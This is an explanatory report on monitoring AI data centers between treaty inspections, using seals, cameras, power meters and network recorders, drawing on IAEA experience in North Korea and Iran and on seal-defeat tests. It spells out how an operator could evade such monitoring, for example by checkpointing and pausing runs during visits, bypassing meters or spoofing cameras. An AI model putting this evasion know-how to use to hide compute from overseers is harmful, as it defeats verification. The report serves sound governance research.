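# Seals, Cameras and Tamper-Evident Meters for Monitoring AI Data Centers Between Inspections

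## Why inspections leave gaps, and what seals, cameras and meters are

An agreement to limit the training of the largest AI systems would need a way for each party to check on the others. The obvious way is inspection, in which officials travel to data centers and look at what the computers there are running. But a computer can start running something different as soon as the inspectors leave. Seals, cameras, power meters and network recorders are instruments that inspectors could leave behind to cover the time until their next visit. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, has used seals and cameras this way for decades. Using these instruments in data centers is still a proposal. No AI agreement yet provides for them, and most of the evidence on how well they would work there comes from laboratories, simulations and calculations.

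The operator, which some papers call the prover, is the company or state that runs the monitored data center. It may want to hide some of what it does there. The verifier is the inspectorate or rival state that checks whether the operator keeps the agreement. Declared work is the computing that the operator tells the verifier about, and covert compute is anything else the operator runs on the monitored machines.

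*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says a verifier must check both that declared work obeys the rules and that there is no undeclared work. Undeclared work may take place in a data center the verifier knows about or in one it doesn't. On-site instruments can only help with the known data centers. Finding secret ones depends on satellites, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers.

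### What a training run is

A model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts those numbers over many steps to improve the model's outputs, while inference runs the finished model to answer requests. The same chips can do both, and they are usually GPUs (graphics processing units), which carry out many simple calculations in parallel.

In each training step, every GPU calculates how the parameters should change to reduce errors on its own batch of examples. The GPUs then exchange results over the network, combine them into one update and apply it. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, describe a cycle that repeats about once a second, with a computing phase that draws a lot of power and a communication phase that draws less. Every step waits for the slowest GPU, so the power draw of thousands of chips rises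 and falls together. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026), which covers how such loads appear to an electricity grid, instead describes power as high and nearly constant during computing, with a brief spike during the exchange. The two accounts differ on whether power rises or falls during the exchange, but both describe a change once per step, and for monitoring that regularity matters more than the direction.

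Baker and Kulp's team counts "the use of thousands of AI chips for multiple months" as large-scale. A run that takes one step per second completes 86,400 steps a day and more than five million in two months.

With that many parts running for that long, something breaks fairly often, so operators save checkpoints at intervals. A checkpoint is a copy of the run's whole state: the parameters, the running totals that the training procedure keeps, and the run's position in the data. When a GPU fails, the operator replaces it, reloads the latest checkpoint and loses only the steps since then. A checkpoint also works after a deliberate stop. Because it is a set of files, the operator can encrypt it, copy it to another building, and resume the run from it days later.

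### Why visits alone fail

If inspectors are in the building for two days out of every thirty, an operator with enough notice can hide a prohibited training run. Before they arrive, it saves a checkpoint, stops the run and loads a permitted job, such as a chatbot service, onto the same GPUs. The inspectors see only the permitted job, and after they leave, the operator reloads the checkpoint and resumes training.

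The run has lost two days in thirty, or about 7% of its time, so a run that needs 90 days of computing now takes a little over 96. Even if saving and reloading took a full hour per visit, the loss would only rise from 6.7% to 6.8%. In general, if inspectors are present for a fraction *f* of the time, a run that needs *T* days takes *T*/(1 − *f*) days. Inspectors would have to be present half the time to double the run's length.

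Surprise visits are of limited help, because an operator may need only minutes to save a checkpoint and start another job, and inspectors need some minutes to get from the front gate to the server hall. Inspectors could then search the disks for a saved checkpoint or for logs from the weeks between inspections, but the operator controls those disks and can wipe them or move the files elsewhere.

Nuclear inspectors who arrive late can still take a sample, because enriched uranium stays enriched. Data center inspectors lack this advantage, because a GPU that trained a forbidden model last week looks the same as one that spent the week answering users' questions.

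### The four instruments

A seal is a uniquely identifiable device that an inspector fixes across an opening, such as a rack door or a cable socket, so that opening it leaves evidence. A seal on a door shows only whether the door has been opened since the inspector closed it. A simple seal doesn't show when the door was opened or what happened inside, though electronic seals can record the time. Without a unique identity, the operator could cut the seal, open the door and fit a new seal undetected.

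A camera records what happens in its field of view and when. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), cameras are already standard inside data centers, but under an agreement, international inspectors would more likely install their own than rely on the operator's. These cameras would mainly serve to show that nobody removes, adds or modifies chips, so they should point at the chips. The survey also proposes joint monitoring of the gates through which equipment enters and leaves. It cites the monitoring rules of START, the US-Soviet treaty on strategic nuclear weapons, as earlier work and rates the idea as highly feasible in less than two years.

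A power meter measures the electricity flowing through a cable. It can clamp around an existing cable at a single rack or where the supply enters the building. Kimpson and his co-authors expect a realistic meter to take about ten readings a second, which is fast enough to detect a pattern in power use that repeats every second. Inference has no such pattern in their model, because the serving software keeps adding and dropping requests at every step. These results come from simulated data centers, since they had no measurements from a real one.

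The network recorder, or network tap, copies or fingerprints the traffic passing along a data cable, recording that certain data went by at a certain time. Traffic between GPUs includes the exchanges that every training step depends on, which makes the recorder potentially the most revealing of the four, and also the most worrying for an operator with trade secrets. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides vet the devices, then compare the traffic with the declared work. Kimpson and colleagues are more sceptical. They group network taps with on-chip logs as channels that require trust in hardware under the operator's control, and prefer power meters for that reason. Mauricio Baker co-wrote both papers. The disagreement is over whether two rivals can build and install a tap that neither could secretly alter, and nobody has yet shown that they can.

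### Evidence about hardware and evidence about use

Seals and cameras give evidence about where the chips are, which cable runs to which socket, and whether anyone has changed either. Power meters and network recorders give evidence about what the chips compute.

Seals and cameras can provide flawless evidence about the hardware without showing what it is being used for. In a hall of 10,000 GPUs with a seal on every rack and a camera in every aisle, the operator can start a training run from another city without anyone opening a door or walking past a camera.

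Evidence of use fails differently, because an instrument covers only what passes through it. If the operator feeds a rack from a second supply cable, the meter on the first cable misses that rack. Similarly, a network recorder misses traffic on a new data cable laid around it. Much of the value of seals and cameras in a data center would therefore lie in guaranteeing that the meters and recorders cover all the machines. Chip counts matter too, because a verifier can't tell whether the declared work accounts for all the computing in the building without knowing how much computing the building can do.

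Evidence of how chips are used is also indirect. A power reading does not show which data the chips are processing or in what number format, and *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), a theoretical analysis, assumes that an operator hiding computation can choose both freely. Energy readings alone therefore put only a loose limit on covert compute.

Inspections can be narrower once instruments are in place. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for new international institutions, suggests that inspectors might examine only randomly chosen chips or racks, to check whether anyone has tampered with the remote monitoring. That would keep them away from most of what an operator considers secret. Secrecy is a serious obstacle to inspection. Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up arms control during the Cold War, and the agreements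 of the early 1970s relied on satellites, seismographs and intelligence-gathering instead.

Seals, cameras and meters are meant to maintain what safeguards specialists call continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record from one inspection to the next, so that inspectors don't have to establish their earlier findings again. Suppose an inspector counts the chips and traces the cables on 2 January. If every seal is intact on 1 February and the camera record has no gaps, the January count still stands. If one camera was off for six hours, the inspector has to consider what could have happened in that aisle during that time, and perhaps count again. A recount can establish what hardware is present, but not how it was used during the gap, because nobody can measure electricity after it has flowed.

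### Readings kept on site and readings sent out

An instrument can store its readings on site until the next visit, or it can immediately send the readings, or just an alarm, out of the building. This determines how soon the verifier learns of a violation. On the schedule of two inspection days in every thirty, a run that starts the morning after inspectors leave can continue for 28 days before anyone reads a stored record. The record would then show that something had happened, which may deter an operator that fears exposure but would do little to stop one that needs only four more weeks to finish.

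Sending data immediately shortens the delay but creates a channel out of a building that holds secrets, so the operator will want to know exactly what passes through it. If the operator also controls the line, it can cut the connection and blame a fault, so the parties would have to agree beforehand on how to interpret an outage. A compromise is to transmit only a short status message or an alarm and keep the full record on site.

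The volume of data also limits what a device can record. A power meter that takes ten four-byte readings a second produces about 100 megabytes in 28 days, which is easy to store or send. Copying all the traffic on a single busy 400-gigabit-per-second cable over the same period would take roughly 120 million gigabytes, so a network recorder has to keep samples or fingerprints instead.

Either way, the operator holds the readings for a time, so the verifier needs authentication, which is proof that the data came from its own instrument and that nobody altered or replayed them. The usual method is for the instrument to sign each record with a secret cryptographic key and include a time or serial number, so that the operator cannot pass off last month's footage as this month's. Authentication protects the data only from the sensor onward. If someone holds a photograph of an empty aisle in front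 of the lens, the camera's images of the photograph will still pass authentication.

For that reason, the instruments and their mountings also have to be tamper-evident, meaning that the verifier can notice interference afterwards even if nothing prevented it. This standard is modest but sensible for equipment that sits for weeks in a building the other side owns, though it works only if someone returns to inspect the equipment.

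### Where the politics stands

The United States and China, whose agreement would matter most, are still at the stage of talks. When President Xi Jinping visited President Donald Trump in Washington in September 2026, the two governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, noted that the White House fact sheet does not define "incident". Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency, gives much the same account, with the next round of talks due in November. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

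Shortly before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed plans for the dialogue. The two sides would share testing methods and create a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). In Shenzhen, the leaders agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI, though *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how this would work. Neither government has announced any right to inspect the other's data centers, let alone to leave instruments in them.

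Researchers' proposals go much further. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, proposed an agreement under which a coalition led by the two countries would restrict the scale of AI training. Verification is central to the agreement because the parties do not trust each other. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, recommended in 2026 that the US government use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

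On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by Chinese and Western authors (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). It discusses how the United States and China could turn goals for AI governance into concrete claims that someone can check. One such claim would be "No undeclared training run took place in this building between 3 and 31 March." Shih, Song and colleagues describe three approaches, oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, and treat them as complementary. They think the mechanisms vary in maturity and that working arrangements will take more research and testing, as well as the involvement of public authorities and industry.

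Researchers disagree somewhat about how soon the technology could be ready. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could verify rules on AI in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme they describe would need purpose-built verification hardware in the data centers and a separate data center, checked by both sides, that can analyze sensitive data without exposing it. Baker and colleagues found plausible answers to every implementation problem they identified, but they expect that operators will probably be able to get around network taps and power sensors until the engineering improves substantially. Many of the devices do not exist yet, and nobody has seriously tested them against attack.

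## What nuclear inspectors leave on site between visits, and how it has worked

The IAEA's system for checking that nuclear material stays in peaceful use, known as safeguards, is based on measurement. Inspectors count fuel assemblies and containers, weigh some of them, measure the radiation they give off and compare the results with the operator's books. On-the-spot measurements are accurate to within a few percent, and laboratory analysis of samples typically to better than 1%. The IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011) describes seals and cameras as a backup to this accounting. They save the agency from repeatedly measuring the same drum of uranium. Nuclear material under seal has normally been measured already and could be measured again.

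### Seals

The most common IAEA seal has long been a small metal cap with a number and unique markings on its inner surfaces. Staff at the agency's headquarters in Vienna record those markings before the seal goes out. At the facility, an inspector measures the contents of a container, such as a drum of enriched uranium, and closes the lid. The inspector then passes a wire through the fastening, secures its ends inside the cap and snaps the cap shut. The seal is for single use, so opening it should leave damage.

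On the next visit, an inspector examines the drum, the wire and the cap, removes the seal, fits a new one and takes the old one back to Vienna. Staff there compare its inner markings with the record. If they match and there is no sign of tampering, the agency accepts that the drum has stayed shut and that the earlier measurement still holds. *Surveying safeguarded material 24/7* (Fournier, 2016), an article in the agency's own magazine, reports that about 16,000 metal cap seals go through this process each year.

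The drawback is that the inspector leaves before the seal has been fully checked, so a good counterfeit might be discovered only in Vienna, after the operator has had more time to move whatever was in the drum. The agency is therefore gradually replacing the metal cap with a field-verifiable passive seal, which inspectors can check in place. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), a report to its member states, gives the benefit as less shipping of seals to headquarters.

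Inspectors could already check one older type of seal, the COBRA, on the spot. It is a cable of many optical fibres, with both ends enclosed in the seal's body. Closing the body cuts some of the fibres at random. When an inspector shines a light through the cable, the uncut fibres form a pattern of bright dots, which a camera records. At the next visit, the inspector takes another picture and compares the two. Fournier reported about 2,000 of these seals a year, usually fitted alongside a metal cap seal.

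The agency also uses electronic seals, which, unlike these two, record when somebody opens them. An electronic seal sends a pulse of light around a loop of fibre at short intervals. If the loop opens, the pulse fails to return, and the seal stores the date, time and duration of the opening in an encrypted memory. This allows the agency to seal a door that the operator has to use. For example, if the operator declares that it opened a store on 9 March from 10:00 to 10:40 to add two containers, the inspector can check the seal's memory for a single forty-minute opening, then review the camera images from that period. A newer model, the Active Universal Asymmetric Seal, had reached eight facilities in four states by mid-2025, and the IAEA finalized the design of a wireless version in 2024.

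Two other devices work without a conventional seal. A laser scanner maps the weld on a spent fuel container in fine detail, so that a later scan can reveal whether anyone has cut and rewelded it. A laser curtain detects anything that enters a defined storage area, so inspectors do not have to seal every cask inside. Laser curtains were working at five facilities in four states by the end of 2024.

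### Cameras

The agency's standard camera is part of its Next Generation Surveillance System. The camera sits in a tamper-indicating housing and has a long-lasting battery, so it keeps recording if someone cuts the building's power. Its protected core contains the optical sensor, the critical electronics and the secret cryptographic keys, along with a mechanism that actively monitors for attempts to break in. Fournier describes three layers of cryptographic protection for the images, which prove that they came from that camera and keep outsiders from viewing them.

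The camera takes still pictures because they use less battery power than video and are easier to review. The interval ranges from one second to ten minutes or more, depending on how quickly someone could do something inspectors would need to see. Moving a heavy cask out of a store may require installing a crane, which is slow enough that a picture every few minutes will do. Enrichment plants need shorter intervals. Over 28 days, one picture every ten minutes produces 4,032 images to review, while one every second produces about 2.4 million.

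A camera in a fuel store might photograph a forklift at 02:10 on a Sunday where its previous image showed an empty floor. The camera signs and encrypts the image, then either transmits it to the agency or stores it until an inspector collects it. Review software compares successive images and flags the change. An inspector then looks at the flagged images and checks whether the operator reported any activity that night. If so, the matter may end there. Otherwise, the inspector has reason to question the operator, check the seals in that part of the store, and perhaps measure the material again.

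Software is doing more of the sorting of camera images. By mid-2025 the IAEA had authorized deep-learning image analysis at seven facilities in Canada and validated it for one in Japan. The agency reports that the software has substantially reduced inspectors' review time. Inspectors still judge whether a flagged movement fits the declared work.

### Sensors that measure with nobody there

Cameras don't detect radiation, so a picture of a cask does not show whether it is full. The agency therefore uses unattended sensors, mostly neutron and gamma-ray detectors, but also instruments that measure temperature, pressure and flow. In 2016 it had around 160 such systems in more than 40 countries, with some 700 detectors and sensors in total.

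Inspectors use these instruments in sequence to monitor spent fuel. After about five years in a cooling pond, the fuel travels in a cask to a storage site a few kilometres away. A battery-powered neutron detector on the cask records the radiation level throughout the trip, so removing fuel on the way would change the readings. The detector can run for up to eight weeks without service. At the storage site, a gamma detector monitors the loading of the silo while a camera films the transfer. Inspectors can then match a jump in radiation to footage of a cask arriving at the silo in the same minute.

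Some of the sensors measure a process rather than guard an object. At research reactors, the agency measures the temperature and flow of the cooling water and calculates the reactor's power from them. If the power exceeds a threshold, inspectors investigate whether the reactor is operating as declared, because the extra output could mean it has been making plutonium. These sensors resemble a data center power meter more closely than the agency's other instruments do. Both measure a physical by-product, which inspectors can use to estimate activity and check it against a declaration. Reactors differ in that extra operation also changes the fuel, which inspectors can examine later.

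The online enrichment monitor, which the agency first installed at Iran's Natanz plant in January 2016, measures the enrichment of uranium gas as it flows through a pipe. A gamma-ray detector measures the amount of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Pressure and temperature sensors give the total amount of gas, and dividing the uranium-235 by this total gives the enrichment level. Sealed boxes and special tubing enclose the components, and a special paint is meant to reveal tampering.

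Many of these systems transmit their data to the agency. At the Rokkasho reprocessing plant in Japan, which separates plutonium from spent fuel, hundreds of detectors send data in real time over a dedicated network to an inspection center at the plant. Elsewhere the data go to Vienna or a regional office. Remote transmission saves trips and lets the agency notice early when an instrument is deteriorating. It has been especially valuable in Ukraine, where the war has restricted inspectors' access. The IAEA says its monitoring systems have played a vital part in preserving continuity of knowledge there.

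### How many instruments there are

Fournier counted more than 23,000 seals in place at nuclear facilities in 2016, along with over 1,400 cameras, up from 1,133 in 2009. In June 2025 the IAEA's safeguards department had about 55,600 active items of equipment on its register. These items, which had cost over €259 million, were in use at headquarters and in 59 states. They include laboratory gear and software, so the total doesn't show how many seals or cameras are in the field. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 sites.

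One total for the number of seals the agency verified in 2021 is 27,900, and another is "over 17,000". They could both be right if the larger figure includes seals checked in place and the smaller one leaves them out. In 2009, the agency's inspectors detached and verified 19,662 seals and checked another 8,532 in place, for a total of 28,194. Applying this breakdown to 2021 is an inference, though the proportions are similar. Detached seals made up 70% of the total in 2009 and would make up about 61% in 2021.

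### How soon inspectors need to know

The agency decides how often to check nuclear material based on how quickly a state could turn it into a weapon. Its timeliness goals state how soon inspectors should be able to detect that a state has diverted material. The goal is one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, which the IAEA (2026) defines as uranium containing 20% or more uranium-235. It is three months for plutonium in spent fuel, which a state would first have to extract, and one year for low-enriched or natural uranium.

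Measuring every container of highly enriched uranium once a month would take a lot of labour. Seals and cameras let inspectors take thorough measurements less often and use the visits in between mainly to confirm that nobody has touched the containers. But if an instrument fails, the agency can be left unable to account for the material on time.

That is one reason to guard important items with two independent devices, such as a seal on the container and a camera pointed at it. The devices should not share a weakness, so that no single fault or trick defeats both. In the year to June 2025, the agency's digital cameras, radiation monitors and electronic seals were available more than 99.9% of the time, with availability defined as one minus the number of failures divided by the number of uses. If two devices each fail once in a thousand uses, for unrelated reasons, both fail together about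 once in a million. Joint failure is more likely if one event can disable both, such as a fire that burns two cameras on the same wall. The 99.9% figure also covers only breakdowns, not resistance to a skilled attacker, which security laboratories have tested separately.

When inspectors find a broken seal, or a camera has stopped and nothing else covered the area, they count and weigh the items again, take new radiation readings and, if necessary, send samples to a laboratory. If the results agree with the operator's books, they fit new seals and start a new record. The agency can determine how much uranium is there now without knowing whether the seal broke by accident.

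### North Korea

Remeasurement requires access, which North Korea has repeatedly withdrawn. The first major loss of information came in 1994, when it unloaded the core of its reactor at Yongbyon without letting inspectors select fuel rods and set them aside for measurement. The condition and positions of particular rods could have shown whether North Korea had replaced fuel earlier and extracted plutonium from it. Inspectors knew about the unloading as it happened, and the rods were still there afterward, but nobody could match them to their old positions. Within weeks, the agency told the UN Security Council that it could no longer establish the reactor's history.

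North Korea then agreed to freeze its plutonium program, and the agency monitored the freeze with seals, cameras and resident inspectors. In December 2002 North Korea cut the seals and disabled the cameras at Yongbyon, including those at a pond holding about 8,000 spent fuel rods. The inspectors knew within days because they were on site and North Korea had announced that it was restarting the program. They had to leave on 31 December. North Korea later said it had reprocessed all the rods, and the agency has never been able to measure how much plutonium it obtained.

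Inspectors returned in 2007 to monitor another shutdown. In April 2009 North Korea told them to remove their seals and switch off their cameras, and they left within days. The agency still prepares for a third attempt if North Korea asks. IAEA's *Safeguards in 2025* lists "enhanced readiness to return" among the agency's tasks.

In both expulsions the seals and cameras made interference obvious, as designed, but they gave other governments at most a few days' warning. Since then, the agency has had to assess activity at Yongbyon from outside, largely through satellite images.

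### Iran

Iran's dealings with the agency changed more gradually, and they show how continuity of knowledge can decay while most of the equipment still works. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with six world powers, Iran accepted monitoring beyond its ordinary obligations, including cameras in the workshops that made rotor tubes and bellows, key parts of the centrifuges that enrich uranium.

**Footage the agency could not watch.** On 23 February 2021 Iran stopped applying the extra measures in the deal, formally called the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA). The two sides agreed as a stopgap that the instruments would keep running and agency technicians would service them every three months, but the data would stay in Iran under seal. Iran's acting ambassador said in 2022 that the agency would not get the recordings until the deal was fully back in force, according to Tasnim's *JCPOA Revival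 Precondition for IAEA Access to Surveillance Camera Data*. The agency hoped to reconstruct the whole period at once if it eventually got the data.

In June 2021 an incident at the centrifuge workshop in Karaj damaged cameras there. Inspectors saw the equipment about ten weeks later, on 4 September. BNN Bloomberg (2021), citing a confidential agency document, reported that they found one of four cameras destroyed, one badly damaged and two apparently intact. The destroyed camera's recording unit and storage medium were missing. Iran did not allow new cameras at Karaj until December, and the agency could not rule out production there in the meantime. Having several cameras in the workshop did not protect the record, because one incident damaged more than one of them.

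When Iran moved production elsewhere, inspectors managed the change more carefully, putting one form of monitoring in place before removing the other. On 22 January 2022 they sealed every production machine at Karaj and then took down the cameras (IAEA, 2022). At a new workshop in Natanz in April, they installed cameras before removing the seals (IAEA, 2022). The machines started up the next day with the cameras recording, but the agency could not see the recordings.

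On 8 June 2022 Iran told the agency to remove its extra monitoring equipment. Over the next three days inspectors removed 27 cameras, the enrichment monitor at Natanz and a flow meter at a heavy water plant, and stored them under agency seals. The cameras had covered centrifuge production, uranium mines and storage facilities, according to The Iran Primer's *JCPOA Faces "Fatal Blow"*. About 40 other cameras remained in the country, as TRT World's *UN warns of 'fatal blow' to nuclear deal* (2022) reported, and inspectors kept visiting the enrichment plants.

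According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022), a report from the first day of the monitoring equipment's removal, the agency might still be able to check Iran's declarations against the data gathered so far if the equipment was running again within three to four weeks. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, called this window "very, very small" in World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*.

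Nobody switched the cameras back on in time. In September, after more than twelve weeks without them, the IAEA's next quarterly report, *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022), set out how to repair the record. Iran would have to hand over all its production records, and the agency would have to confirm that they were consistent, carry out additional checks, and verify that the stored footage was complete and accurate. Even if all this went well, "considerable challenges would remain" in confirming how many centrifuges and how much heavy water Iran had.

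The agency lost much less of its knowledge of the uranium. Inspectors still had regular access to the enrichment plants in 2022 and could verify the enriched uranium after it left the centrifuges. They could count the rotor tubes Iran showed them, but they could not tell from that count whether Iran had made others during the gap and taken them elsewhere.

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and the International Atomic Energy Agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency by law in July. It agreed on new procedures with the agency in September but declared that agreement void in November. The United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026.

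Before the first attacks, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. It had verified all but 8 kilograms of that. A year later, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reported that the agency could give no information on the stockpile's size, composition or whereabouts. The agency had also lacked access to the centrifuge workshops since February 2021 and could not say how many centrifuges Iran had. Satellite images showed vehicles regularly coming and going near a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the material, but not what they carried.

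By November 2026 inspectors had not verified Iran's highly enriched uranium for seventeen months, although the goal is to verify it every month. Grossi told the agency's board that the only inspections of the past quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). The agency has never inspected one of the enrichment plants, which Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began that day. The agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, 2026).

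The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of stonewalling. Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, replied that holding Iran responsible for the disruption blames the victim of an attack, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) from Press TV, Iran's state broadcaster. The agency acknowledges that the attacks created an unprecedented situation but insists that Iran's legal obligations still apply. Whoever is right, much of the loss could in principle be repaired. If inspectors find the uranium, they can weigh it and determine its enrichment, as they did before, but they have no comparable way to establish how many centrifuges Iran produced in the years they could not monitor.

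### Who leaves instruments behind

The IAEA is an international inspectorate, but under an AI agreement the United States and China might inspect each other instead, which could affect how much equipment stays on site. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, analyzed an Uppsala University database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. It found that institutional inspectors used remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of states that inspected each other.

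Who inspects depends on how many countries take part. Bilateral treaties relied on the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time, while multilateral treaties used institutional inspectors in 47% of cases. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for example, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched what left the gate. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Two states with one or two sites each can keep inspectors there permanently, but an agency with over a thousand sites can't, so it needs cameras.

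The Uppsala figures describe what treaties provided for, and do not show that remote monitoring worked better where parties chose it. The difference may also reflect what the treaties covered. Nuclear material stays in known buildings for years, which suits seals and cameras, whereas many bilateral treaties limited missiles that satellites could count. All ten clauses in the database that protect satellites and other national surveillance from interference come from bilateral treaties. Still, if the United States and China want their inspectors to leave instruments in each other's data centers, they will find few bilateral precedents. Andersson Sundén and colleagues favor a new international organization that would rely mainly on continuous monitoring and use inspections to follow up anomalies.

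### Uranium, centrifuges and computing

A data center's stock of chips is most like uranium among the things the IAEA monitors, because inspectors can count it again after a seal breaks. Training is more like the manufacture of centrifuge parts at Karaj, since inspectors cannot reconstruct either activity by examining the equipment later. Training is the harder of the two to monitor, because a rotor tube made in secret still exists somewhere as a piece of metal, while a finished model is only a file.

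That leaves the instrument's recording as the main evidence. The IAEA listed production records, extra checks and stored footage as ways to repair the gaps in its monitoring of Iran, but a data center has only weak equivalents. The records would be the operator's own logs, with no stock of material to check them against. A verifier of AI training would therefore have more reason than the IAEA to insist on duplicate recorders and to get the data out of the building promptly. From February 2021 to June 2022, the agency's instruments in Iran collected data that stayed in Iran, which gave Tehran something to bargain with. A data center operator would gain the same leverage if the recordings stayed on its premises.

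The one-month goal for highly enriched uranium has no counterpart in AI either, since nobody has agreed how far a forbidden training run may get before the verifier must know. A monthly check would catch a 90-day run by the time it was about a third complete. Shorter runs would need more frequent checks, and faster chips and better training methods keep changing how long a given run takes.

Decades of nuclear practice also cannot show whether tampering has ever gone undetected. North Korea announced what it was doing, Iran sent a letter, and the damage at Karaj was plain once inspectors could look, so these breaches were all open. If a state had ever opened and reclosed a seal without leaving a trace, or fed a camera false images that passed review, the agency would have counted that instrument as a success in its statistics.

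## Security tests of seals and instruments, and the problem of mutual trust

Laboratory tests can show whether someone could open a seal and close it again without leaving a trace. A seal that looks intact proves little unless it has an identity that nobody can copy, opening it leaves evidence that nobody can erase, and the checking procedure finds that evidence.

### Laboratory tests of seals

A team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons for the US government, spent years trying to defeat seals. *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) reported on 198 seals that the team had not covered before, along with new results for earlier ones. The team devised and demonstrated 289 attacks, at least one for each seal. Every seal could be defeated quickly with low-tech methods available to almost anyone. Price was a poor guide to security,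 and high-tech seals were no harder to defeat than many low-tech ones. Another Los Alamos study, *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals*, reached similar conclusions about 79 seals, some of which were in use or under consideration for nuclear security and arms control.

The 2002 results are old and come from a laboratory. They do not show that anyone has beaten a seal at a nuclear facility, where a camera may cover the same door. Still, a state could practise on its own copies for as long as it liked, so an intact seal is weaker evidence than it seems. According to the studies, simple changes to a seal, or to how people use it, could often make it dramatically more effective, but users almost never made them.

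Some of the weakness of seals comes from how people check them. In *How to be a Better Seal User*, Johnston (2003) complained of misconceptions, wishful thinking and poor practice among the people who rely on seals. Even checking the IAEA's metal cap seal depends on judgment. Staff look at it and feel it for anything worrying, which Heidi Smartt, who worked on a possible replacement at Sandia National Laboratories, called "relatively subjective" in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. To check the agency's newer passive seal, inspectors instead compare photographs of a unique pattern etched on its surface.

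A second weakness is that a conventional seal must preserve the evidence of an opening until an inspector arrives, perhaps months later. Johnston, Warner and colleagues (2006), in *New Tamper-Indicating Seals*, proposed "anti-evidence" seals. Such a seal holds a secret value that the inspector can check, and it erases the value as soon as it detects an opening. The intruder then has no evidence to clean up and no way to restore the value.

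Sandia's researchers have tried to make evidence of tampering permanent through chemistry. Their prototype seal contains coloured beads soaked in L-DOPA, a compound that turns dark brown on contact with oxygen. Damage lets air in and leaves an irreversible stain, which may appear within an hour and is obvious within a day. The beads also form a random swirl of colours that would be extremely hard to copy. The researchers have made whole enclosures from the same material, and the stain can show where someone attacked the enclosure.

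Random structure can protect both seals and sensors. Philippe and d'Errico (2020), in *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections*, built a passive neutron detector whose physical makeup identifies it. They wanted to avoid electronics because an attacker can alter hardware at a scale smaller than a transistor and can extract cryptographic keys. A neutron detector would be no use in a data center, but the same concerns about electronics apply to power meters.

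### Cases that detect an intruder

A seal covers one opening, whereas the system in *Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2021) monitors the whole inside of a computer case. It uses two antennas in a closed metal case to measure how radio waves travel between them. The waves reflect off everything inside, so the received signal works as a fingerprint of the contents. The system records a reference signal at the start and keeps comparing new measurements with it. If the difference passes a threshold, the system raises an alarm, and the computer can wipe its secrets.

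In tests, a robot lowered metal needles through holes in the lid. In an empty box, the system reliably detected a needle 0.1 millimetres thick at a depth of 16 millimetres. Detection is harder in a running server, where the fans turn and the temperature swings, but over a period of ten days the system detected a needle 1 millimetre thick pushed in 40 millimetres. Opening the lid would disturb the waves far more than a needle does. Engineers could add the antennas to existing servers and take a new reference measurement after a legitimate repair, though the verifier would want someone present when they did.

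The original design assumed that nobody could work out the radio pattern inside a case. Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, doubted this and added a panel of 64 small reflectors that can change the pattern. An attacker who does not know the panel's current setting cannot predict the correct signal. They also found that the system detected tampering less reliably when it used less of the radio spectrum, which regulators might require. With the threshold set so that no false alarms occurred, it found needles at all 250 test positions using a 7-gigahertz band, but missed 77% of them using a 20-megahertz band. Changing the panel's setting helped, but 50 random settings at the same frequency still gave miss rates of 36% to 70%.

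Nobody has shown that this would work across a server hall. A hall with 10,000 GPUs, at eight per server, has 1,250 servers. If each server gave one false alarm a year, guards would have to respond to more than three alarms a day. A ten-day test of one server cannot show whether the real rate would be that low. The operator would also have to accept a radio transmitter, perhaps supplied by a rival state, inside every server.

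### Why neither side can certify the other's chips

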